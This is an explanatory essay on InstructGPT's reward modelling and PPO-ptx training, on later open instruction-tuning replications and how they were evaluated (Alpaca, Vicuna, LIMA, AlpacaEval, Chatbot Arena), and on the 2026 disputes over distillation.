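Most of the comparisons used responses from supervised models, and some used responses from models already trained with PPO. Labelers graded each response from 1 to 7, answered questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction, and then ranked all the responses to the prompt.

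A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the loss for one prompt is the average of the Bradley-Terry loss over all its pairs:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \log \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(r(x, y_i) - r(x, y_j)\big).$$

Suppose a reward model gives four responses the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the labeler ranks them in that order. Three of the six pairs have a score gap of 1 and a loss of 0.313 each, two have a gap of 2 and a loss of 0.127 each, and one has a gap of 3 and a loss of 0.049. The average loss is 0.21. If the labeler swaps the top two responses, the average rises to 0.37. The InstructGPT team dropped pairs that the labeler had ranked as ties.

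At first, the team treated each pair of responses as a separate example and shuffled the pairs together. The reward model overfitted in a single pass because the pairs overlap. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so the network could train on the same text eight times in one epoch. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch, where they contribute to a single update. This also reduces computation, since the network scores each response once instead of eight times. A batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304 pairs. The whole training set would yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before removing ties, compared with about 65,000 in Stiennon's project.

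A single reward model with 6 billion parameters served policies of every size. Reward models with 175 billion parameters sometimes reached a lower loss, but their training was less stable and using them would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. To test whether the reward model had learned preferences specific to the labelers it was trained on, the team divided the labelers into five groups and trained on four groups at a time. The resulting models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6 percent of those made by labelers in the group left out. The first figure is about the same as the rate at which labelers agreed with each other.

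### Reinforcement learning and PPO-ptx

The last step used PPO with a KL penalty, as in the summarization work. It made GPT-3 better at customers' requests but worse at several standard tests of language ability. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax" and worry that developers will avoid safer training methods if the tax is high. Their remedy, PPO-ptx, continues pretraining during reinforcement learning. The policy maximizes

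$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big].$$

The first part is the familiar reward with its KL penalty. The second is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, averaged over passages $z$ from GPT-3's original training data. For each small batch, the program computes the PPO gradient (the direction in which to change the parameters) and the pretraining gradient, multiplies the pretraining gradient by $\gamma$, and updates the parameters using the sum. The team set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8. With $\gamma = 0$, the method is ordinary PPO. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the PPO-ptx models.

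The table gives results for the models with 175 billion parameters on a scale of 0 to 100. In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage, and DROP often requires arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the continuation of a description that makes sense. In the few-shot versions, the prompt includes solved examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
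| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

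PPO-ptx recovered most of the lost performance on translation and few-shot SQuADv2 and scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. On DROP without examples, it recovered only 2 of the 14 lost points. Supervised fine-tuning had already caused most of that drop, so reinforcement learning was not the only source of the alignment tax. With examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx came within 2 points of GPT-3 on DROP, which suggests that the model kept most of the ability but no longer showed it without examples.

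The team also tried to recover the test scores by strengthening the KL penalty on its smallest model, using GPT-3 as the reference model. Even with $\beta$ raised to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, the scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The KL penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, whereas pretraining text covers far more of what GPT-3 had learned. But PPO-ptx doubled the training time, because it needed eight pretraining examples for every response the policy generated.

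Reinforcement learning ran for 256,000 responses, about eight for each prompt. The SFT model with 175 billion parameters took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing and the PPO-ptx model 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second.)

### What labelers preferred

On prompts from new customers, labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prefix. Two researchers had each spent an hour looking for a good prefix, and the team used the one the reward model scored highest. A longer search might have narrowed the gap.

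The test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results barely changed. Newly hired labelers who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did.

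Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the 16-epoch SFT model of the same size 73 percent of the time. This is the paper's best measure of what comparisons and reinforcement learning added to demonstrations, but it doesn't show how much spending the same money on more demonstrations would have helped. Wu's experiment with book passages, which matched the numbers of labels, is better evidence on that question.

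### FLAN and T0

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks written as instructions. They used about a million examples from each and saved copies of the model at intervals. For each collection, they kept the copy that scored highest on the reward model. Because the reward model was trained on judgments from OpenAI's own labelers, this selection, if anything, helped the FLAN and T0 models in the test that followed.

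Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time. Comparing the FLAN and T0 models with the SFT baseline isolates the effect of the data better, because none of the three used reinforcement learning. The baseline was trained on about 13,000 demonstrations, and the other two on some 900,000 examples from public datasets. Yet the FLAN model won only 30 percent of its comparisons with the baseline, and the T0 model only 27 percent. Ouyang and colleagues understate the gap when they describe the two models as slightly worse than the baseline.

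Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons why labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 models fine-tuned on FLAN and T0. First, public datasets favor tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18 percent of the prompts from OpenAI's customers, while writing and brainstorming made up 57 percent. Second, the requests in public datasets are less varied. Both reasons concern OpenAI's customers, so the result doesn't show that FLAN and T0 are worse for the kinds of tasks they contain. Ouyang and colleagues expect the most capable model to use both public datasets and customer prompts.

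### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Some customer tasks, such as summarization, require a model to use only the text it receives. On these tasks, 21 percent of InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information, compared with 41 percent of GPT-3's.

The evidence from TruthfulQA is less clear. This test has 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that a model may answer by repeating a common myth. An automated grader rated 25 percent of GPT-3's answers and 69 percent of InstructGPT's as both true and informative. Human graders found a smaller gain. The paper's introduction says InstructGPT did about twice as well as GPT-3, while its results section calls the improvement "small but significant". The acknowledgments thank two of the test's creators for pointing out that the automated grader overstated the gains. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than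 GPT-3 of the same size.

The team tested toxicity by having models continue sentences, some of which were offensive. When the prompt asked for a respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, there was no difference. When the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT's average toxicity score was 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. Training had made the model follow instructions more closely, including requests for offensive language. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3.

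The model followed some instructions that its training data hardly covered. It answered questions about computer code and wrote a French story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, but it wrote most of the Swedish version in English. It also went along with false premises, offering several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It hedged when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, replying that nobody could predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility.

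### Inherited, adapted and new

| Component | Earlier version | InstructGPT | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of training | Supervised model, reward model, PPO (Stiennon) | The same | Inherited |
| KL penalty | Jaques, Ziegler | The same, with $\beta = 0.02$ | Inherited |
| Value network | Separate, initialized from the reward model (Stiennon) | The same, with one size for all policies | Inherited |
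| Demonstrations | Reddit users' summaries (Stiennon), labelers' summaries (Wu) | Labelers' responses to many kinds of prompt | Adapted |
| Human judgments | Best of four (Ziegler), better of two (Stiennon) | Rankings of four to nine | Adapted |
| Reward model loss | Bradley-Terry loss on pairs | The same, with all pairs from a prompt in one batch | Adapted |
| Care of labelers | Training, chat room, feedback (Stiennon) | The same, plus a test on sensitive content | Adapted |
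| PPO updates | Four passes over each batch | One pass | Adapted |
| Range of tasks | One kind of task per model | Whatever customers asked for | New |
| Pretraining gradients | None | PPO-ptx | New |

InstructGPT took almost all of its learning algorithm from earlier work. PPO-ptx, one of its two new components, limited the drop in test scores but made little difference to labelers' preferences. InstructGPT's success with customers therefore owes more to its prompts and labels than to any new algorithm, so the data was the hardest part for outsiders to copy.

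Ouyang and colleagues also list alternatives to PPO for future work: expert iteration, imitation of the better responses in the comparison data, control codes, and the use of labelers' edits or written criticism. Other researchers had already tried similar methods. The paper doesn't compare these alternatives with PPO, so it can't show that reinforcement learning was necessary for the result.

### What OpenAI did not release

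OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, their training code, the customers' prompts, the contractors' demonstrations or the rankings. The sample customer prompts in the paper are fictional, written by researchers to resemble real ones. OpenAI had an obvious reason to keep the real ones private, since it had notified customers in the Playground about training on their prompts but not about publishing them. That reason doesn't apply to the prompts that contractors wrote.

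The team did release its labeling instructions and samples of the models' output on public tests. The paper's appendices list many settings and show which ones need care in a replication. Changing the reward model's learning rate by 50% made little difference, but a second epoch quickly ruined the model. PPO without pretraining gradients broke down at learning rates above about $8 \times 10^{-6}$. Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with no KL penalty and to those trained with a KL coefficient of $\beta = 2$.

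Some necessary details are missing or inconsistent. The paper doesn't report how often labelers ranked four responses and how often nine, or what share of the comparisons involved PPO models. It gives the range of learning rates the team tried for the policy, but its text doesn't give the final choice. In the main text, the reward model starts from the SFT model, but an appendix says the final one started from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on nine public datasets, "mostly for historical reasons". This inconsistency is harmless because the team got similar results either way.

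OpenAI later disclosed less about its data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of how much AI companies disclose, gives the company 0 for describing how it acquired its models' data. As evidence, it cites a sentence about the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini that lists only public sources, partners, users, and human trainers and researchers as the sources of their data. By comparison, the InstructGPT paper gives the number of contractors, how OpenAI chose them, and how many prompts came from contractors and from customers.

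### FeedME, and the model that people actually used

Without the weights, outside researchers could study InstructGPT only through OpenAI's API, a paid service that lets programs send requests to its models. The models available there in 2022 were not the ones in the paper. In January, OpenAI announced that its InstructGPT models, trained with RLHF, were now the default on the API. It explained in a footnote that these were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different" method that it would describe in a later publication.

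Many readers missed the footnote or its significance and assumed that text-davinci-002, one of the deployed models, had been trained with RLHF. Late in 2022, OpenAI published an index of its models for researchers. According to the index, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were trained with FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model responses that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. This is the filtered fine-tuning described in the previous section, with people doing the filtering. The index listed PPO only for the newer text-davinci-003.

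*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a correction posted on the forum LessWrong, shows how far the mistake had spread. In the original post, its author described how text-davinci-002 kept giving the same few responses, and attributed this to RLHF in the title. The author had discussed these findings with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected that the model might not have been trained with RLHF.

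Some people later accused OpenAI of lying, saying it had used one name for two sets of models, put the difference in a footnote and left a widespread misunderstanding uncorrected for most of a year. "Slightly different" was also a strange description of a method with no reinforcement learning, since reinforcement learning was the subject of the announcement. Others reply that the footnote was public, that OpenAI never claimed text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper, and that some of its researchers did clear up the confusion. The announcement was misleading, because its main text says the models it describes are the deployed ones. But a company that meant to deceive would probably not have added the footnote, so carelessness seems more likely.

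Either way, studies that had compared GPT-3 with text-davinci-002 to find the effects of RLHF had measured something else. RLHF may still have contributed to the repetitive responses, however. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, fine-tuning on their samples could have reproduced their behavior in text-davinci-002. The correction's author also noted that models trained with RLHF did seem to behave this way.

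Nobody outside OpenAI could separate the effect of PPO from other changes between the models. Only the newer of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 had used PPO, but the two could also differ in their data, because OpenAI warned that it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time. The original GPT-3 was no better as a baseline, since the index classed text-davinci-002 as GPT-3.5, a name OpenAI had not used in public before. Researchers can't repeat the comparisons, because OpenAI (2023) announced that it would withdraw its older completion models on January 4, 2024.

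## Rebuilding the supervised step, and judging the result

Outside groups needed thousands of instructions with good responses to rebuild InstructGPT's first step. OpenAI had kept its own private, so these groups converted existing datasets, asked people to write new examples, or used another language model to write them. Fine-tuning on these examples was cheap, but judging the resulting model was much harder.

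### Public tasks rewritten as instructions

Researchers have long built datasets for single language tasks. In one common kind, each example is a pair of sentences labeled by whether the first implies the second. A template such as "Here is a fact: [sentence 1]. Does it follow that [sentence 2]?" turns each pair into an instruction and its label into the response. A few templates per dataset therefore produce a very large number of examples.

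Natural Instructions, which Swaroop Mishra and colleagues published in 2021, reused the instructions that dataset builders had given crowdworkers for 61 tasks. Its successor covered more than 1,600 tasks. For FLAN, a Google team wrote about ten templates for each of 62 datasets, grouped the datasets by kind of task, and tested the model on kinds left out of its training. FLAN, which had 137 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw solved examples. The same training worsened results on unseen kinds of task in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. T0, from a research collaboration that Hugging Face organized, used prompts written by volunteers. It had 11 billion parameters and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 unseen datasets.

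Anyone can inspect and reuse these collections, but most of their responses are a label or a short phrase. Such short responses help explain why OpenAI's labelers rated FLAN and T0 so poorly.

### Responses written by employees

In the spring of 2023, the data software company Databricks asked its staff to write instructions and responses. More than 5,000 employees produced about 15,000 examples in categories taken from the InstructGPT paper, such as brainstorming, summarization and answering questions. The company told them not to use text from generative AI. It then released the dataset, databricks-dolly-15k, under a license that allows commercial use, along with Dolly 2.0, a model trained on the dataset.

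Dolly is among the early open collections closest to InstructGPT's demonstrations. It is about the same size, but Databricks relied on staff volunteers, whereas OpenAI used contractors it had screened. OpenAssistant, another volunteer project of 2023, collected rankings as well as responses.

### Self-Instruct

Writing new tasks takes creativity, and solving them takes expertise. With *Self-Instruct* (2022), Yizhong Wang and colleagues gave both jobs to a base model, GPT-3:

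1. People wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and a solved example.
2. A program put eight tasks from the pool into a prompt, and GPT-3 continued the list with new instructions.
3. GPT-3 classified each new instruction by whether the answer had to come from a fixed set of labels.
4. GPT-3 wrote examples. It usually wrote the input first and then the output. For tasks with fixed labels it wrote the label first and then an input to fit, because otherwise most of its inputs suited the same label.
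5. The program discarded instructions that overlapped heavily with one already in the pool, and those about things a text model can't handle, such as images. The rest joined the pool, and the cycle began again.
6. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the result.

The process produced about 52,000 instructions. When the team checked 200 of them, 92 percent described a sensible task, but only 58 percent of the outputs were correct. Training on this data still raised GPT-3's score from 7 to 40 on unseen tasks from the successor to Natural Instructions, about one point below text-davinci-001, one of OpenAI's FeedME models. The flawed examples could hardly have taught GPT-3 the tasks themselves, so it probably learned mainly to treat an instruction as something to carry out.

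Others also made instruction data without a stronger model. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used web pages written by people as the responses. A model generated an instruction that each page might answer, then selected the best pairs for further training. After two rounds, the resulting version of LLaMA outperformed, on a public leaderboard, every other LLaMA-based model that had not learned from a stronger model's outputs. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) extended Self-Instruct by giving the base model specific topics to make its instructions more varied.

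### Alpaca and Vicuna

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) started *Alpaca* from the same 175 tasks but used a stronger model, text-davinci-003, to generate 52,000 instructions and responses for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on them took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. Alpaca was trained without human comparisons or reinforcement learning, but it learned from the output of a model trained with both.

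LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), from students and faculty at several American universities, followed about two weeks later. The team collected about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT. Unlike Alpaca's data, these contained real users' requests and often ran over several turns. Training LLaMA 13B on them took a day on eight GPUs and cost around $300. LMSYS released the model's weights and training code, but had no plan to release the conversations.

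### Small panels and model judges

Alpaca's five student authors did a blind comparison of its answers with those of text-davinci-003. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With 179 comparisons, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so Alpaca's true win rate could be anywhere from 43 to 58 percent. The questions were mostly everyday requests, such as writing emails and social media posts. Taori and colleagues called the evaluation limited and noted that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

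LMSYS replaced the people with GPT-4. GPT-4 helped write 80 questions in eight categories, then read Vicuna's answer beside another model's and graded each out of ten. The team added up the grades:

| Compared with | Other model's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca 13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard (Google) | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

The announcement's claim of "90%* ChatGPT Quality" comes from the last row, where Vicuna's total of 638 is 92 percent of ChatGPT's 693. A note to the asterisk calls the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The totals are hard to interpret because GPT-4 graded generously. LLaMA, a base model, averaged 6.4 out of ten, which gave it 74 percent of Vicuna's total in the same comparison. The grades also depended on which answers were compared, and Vicuna's total varied by 66 points depending on the other model. GPT-4 preferred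 ChatGPT's answer on 55 percent of the questions and rated Vicuna's as equal or better on the other 45 percent. LMSYS also noticed that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code.

In a follow-up study the same year, members of the group found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Model judges also tended to favor longer answers and whichever answer came first. When the researchers padded answers by repeating a list in different words, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version 91 percent of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 9 percent of the time.

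### AlpacaEval and the length correction

Yann Dubois and colleagues at Stanford built AlpacaEval, an automatic test with 805 instructions. A strong model compares each response with one from a fixed baseline, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Developers soon found that longer responses raised the score.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows how much a judge's bias toward longer answers can hide. Suppose a replica's answers score 1.0 lower than the baseline's, so that an unbiased judge would prefer them 27 percent of the time. If a biased judge adds 1.0 to the score of the longer answer, and the replica's answer is always longer, the replica wins half of the comparisons and appears equal to the baseline.

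In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues estimate the effect and remove it. They fit the judge's choices with

$$P(\text{model wins on } x) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\theta + \phi\,\ell(x) + \psi\,h(x)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the difference in quality, $\ell(x)$ a measure of how much longer the model's response is, and $h(x)$ the difficulty of the instruction. The weights $\phi$ and $\psi$ come from the data. Setting $\ell(x)$ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the win rate to expect if both responses were equally long. In the example, it falls from 50 percent back to 27.

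The researchers tested the correction by asking GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline, to be brief or wordy. Its win rate ranged from 23 to 64 percent without the correction and from 42 to 52 percent with it. The correction covers only length, so a model can still gain from a confident tone or neat lists. The correction may also discount some real merit, because a longer answer sometimes contains more useful information.

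### Chatbot Arena

LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena in 2023 to collect judgments from many more people. A visitor types any request, reads the responses of two unnamed models, and votes, after which the website reveals the models' names. The organizers fit a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and publish a ranking. The requests are always new, so developers can't train on the answers, but few visitors check whether a response is true. In 2024 the organizers added "style control", which estimates the effects of length, headings, bold type and lists, much as AlpacaEval's correction does for length.

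In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation took second place on Chatbot Arena. The version Meta released to the public came 32nd when the organizers tested it. Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the launch. Companies could test many versions and publish only the best result. Google and OpenAI also each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weights models together received about 30 percent.

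Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates quality. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

LMArena, as the organizers now called themselves, replied that any developer could test unreleased models and that it had published this policy long before. It saw nothing unfair in one company choosing to submit more versions than another, and it disputed some of the paper's figures. New votes after a model's release correct a lucky score over time, but they don't remove the advantage of a version chosen because visitors liked its manner, since new voters favor the same manner. Developers with more money can also run more trials, even if all have the same right to test.

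### The imitation study

The most thorough check of models such as Alpaca and Vicuna was *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). It came from a Berkeley team, several of whom had just built a similar chatbot, Koala. They varied the amount of imitation data and the strength of the base model separately, fine-tuning GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output.

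Their broad dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research collection, and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. The requests were varied. The average BLEU overlap between a request and its nearest neighbor in the dataset was 8 percent, compared with 61 percent for a similarly sized set from the successor to Natural Instructions. A second dataset, for imitating ChatGPT on one task only, contained 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a test of knowledge about the subjects of Wikipedia articles.

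About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests. They rated roughly 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Training on more imitation data barely changed the ratings, while using a larger base model improved them. The trends were the same when GPT-4 judged the answers.

Tests with known answers gave a very different picture. On general knowledge, programming and factual questions, broad imitation left accuracy level with the base model's or lower, however much data the team used. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, the version they published at a conference, added mathematics, with the same result, and news summarization:

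| Model | Natural Questions, accuracy (%) | News summaries, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 27.3 |
| With broad imitation data | 15 | 30.7 |
| With imitation data for the task | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 39.9 |

Training LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT only on factual questions closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between their test scores. Training it to imitate ChatGPT more broadly lowered LLaMA's score on the same test by 5 points.

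The models had copied ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13 percent of the time, and the imitation model with the most data did so 81 percent of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83 percent of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its content was wrong. Crowdworkers without expertise or much time could easily miss the errors. Copying the style had some value, because the models also picked up ChatGPT's tendency to avoid toxic text.

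The study shows that approval from casual judges is poor evidence of equal ability, and that training a weak base model on a moderate amount of general conversation doesn't give it the knowledge of a strong one. But the results for single tasks suggest that imitation can transfer skill, and broad imitation did raise the summarization score. Part of the drop on Natural Questions may come from format. The test requires an exact short answer, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training data conflicts with tests of this sort.

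"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" lists other limits. ChatGPT's training data may have contained some of the test questions, which would inflate its lead over the imitation models. The team used simple data collection methods and only supervised fine-tuning, although ChatGPT could also have supplied comparisons for reinforcement learning. They used size as a stand-in for the quality of the base model and tested nothing larger than 13 billion parameters. The 2023 abstract called imitation "a false promise". The 2024 abstract is milder and says imitation is useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic outputs.

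### Whether a thousand examples are enough

If fine-tuning mostly teaches style, a few good examples might work as well as tens of thousands of machine-written ones. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this at Meta by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from online forums and the how-to website wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves in a uniform style, and edited 50 from the successor to Natural Instructions. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while later training teaches it which format to use with people.

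Crowdworkers compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's as equal or better 65 percent of the time against text-davinci-003, 58 percent against Bard, 46 percent against Claude and 43 percent against GPT-4. LIMA also beat LLaMA 65B trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Adding 30 sample conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45 to 76 percent.

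In tests with a smaller LLaMA, filtering the examples for quality raised ChatGPT's grade of the responses by half a point on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many examples, without making the prompts more varied, brought no gain. Zhou and colleagues admit that good examples are slow to write and that LIMA was less robust than commercial products. LIMA responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

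LIMA does not show that InstructGPT's later steps were unnecessary, because text-davinci-003 started from a different base model. In LIMA, Zhou and colleagues also measured quality almost entirely by what judges liked, a weakness that Gudibande and colleagues had found in other evaluations. Both teams think that ability comes mainly from pretraining.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with right answers instead. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The first solved 14.7 percent of new problems and the second 46.5 percent. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's judging instructions, rated the first model's responses better 84.4 percent of the time and the second's 0.24 percent. On questions that require combining several facts, however, GPT-4o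 favored the more accurate model, by 57 to 20 percent.

Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of examples $D$ and found that performance $P$ followed a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, in mathematics, programming, reasoning and instruction following. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling over thousands of examples. A small dataset can therefore make a model sound like an assistant without bringing out everything it can learn to do.

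### Imitation data that transfers skill

Later projects had more success by imitating large amounts of worked reasoning. In June 2023, Microsoft researchers trained Orca, a version of LLaMA 13B, on about five million responses from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4, many of which explained their steps. On difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna and about as high as ChatGPT. Its base model was the same size as the largest in the imitation study, so the data must account for much of the difference.

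DeepSeek reported a stronger result in January 2025. It fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1, most of them with long worked solutions. A 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, trained this way, solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. A base model of the same family and size, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead, solved 47 percent. The student models already had strong mathematical training, which fits the Berkeley team's view that the base model matters. But fine-tuning still made their answers more accurate, and a program could check this.

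### What the terms of use forbid

Taori and colleagues barred commercial use of Alpaca because LLaMA's license allowed only non-commercial use, Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003's output to develop competing models. Vicuna's online demo carried similar restrictions. Databricks trained its first Dolly model on Alpaca's data, then had its staff write new examples so that businesses could use the next version.

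Such terms are contracts, which normally bind only those who accept them. A company that opens an OpenAI account has agreed to the terms. It is less clear how they apply to someone who downloads conversations that other people posted, or who trains on a public dataset without knowing that a closed model wrote part of it.

### The dispute over distillation in 2026

Companies now usually call this use of another model's output "distillation". In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek and others were using it to "free-ride" on OpenAI's investments. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Its statement, quoted in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026), described about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic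 attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The total is some 300 times the size of Alpaca's dataset, though DeepSeek's share is only about three times its size. Anthropic called distillation legitimate in general, but objected to competitors using it to acquire abilities at a fraction of the cost, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions.

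The dispute sharpened in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weights model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 contained Fable's outputs. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee who pointed out that Fable had become public only about two weeks before K3. So short a gap makes it implausible that K3 depended on Fable from the start, but it doesn't rule out a late round of fine-tuning or the use of older Claude models.

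The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* (2026) describes a finding by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its responses. This suggests that K3's training data included text from Claude, but it doesn't show how that text got there, since such text is also common on the web.

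Anthropic later published more specific claims, which NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* summarizes. The company said that Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and it believes that Moonshot then trained on the answers. Moonshot declined to comment, and China's Commerce Ministry had already said that such accusations had "no factual or legal basis". Anthropic can see the traffic on its own service, but the claim about training is an inference, and it comes from a competitor.

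American companies disagreed about what should follow. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, published a short open letter calling for investment in a "strong, open ecosystem" for AI. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reports in *Public Intelligence* that the whole technology sector except Anthropic signed it, and that it was partly a plea to the Trump administration not to ban open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the United States should "ban industrial-scale distillation" but said he was not asking for a ban on open-weights models. Recht calls this position contradictory in *Open and Shut*.

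Opponents of restrictions argue that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Recht adds that AI companies trained on other people's books and websites and defended this as fair use, so others should be free to train on the models' output. He also fears that a ban would concentrate power in OpenAI and Anthropic. These are strong arguments against calling the practice "theft", but the complaint about false accounts and broken agreements would stand even if every output were free to copy. Supporters of restrictions reply that nobody will pay to develop a leading model if rivals can copy its abilities cheaply. Their argument depends on distillation transferring real skill, as it did for Orca and for DeepSeek's smaller models.

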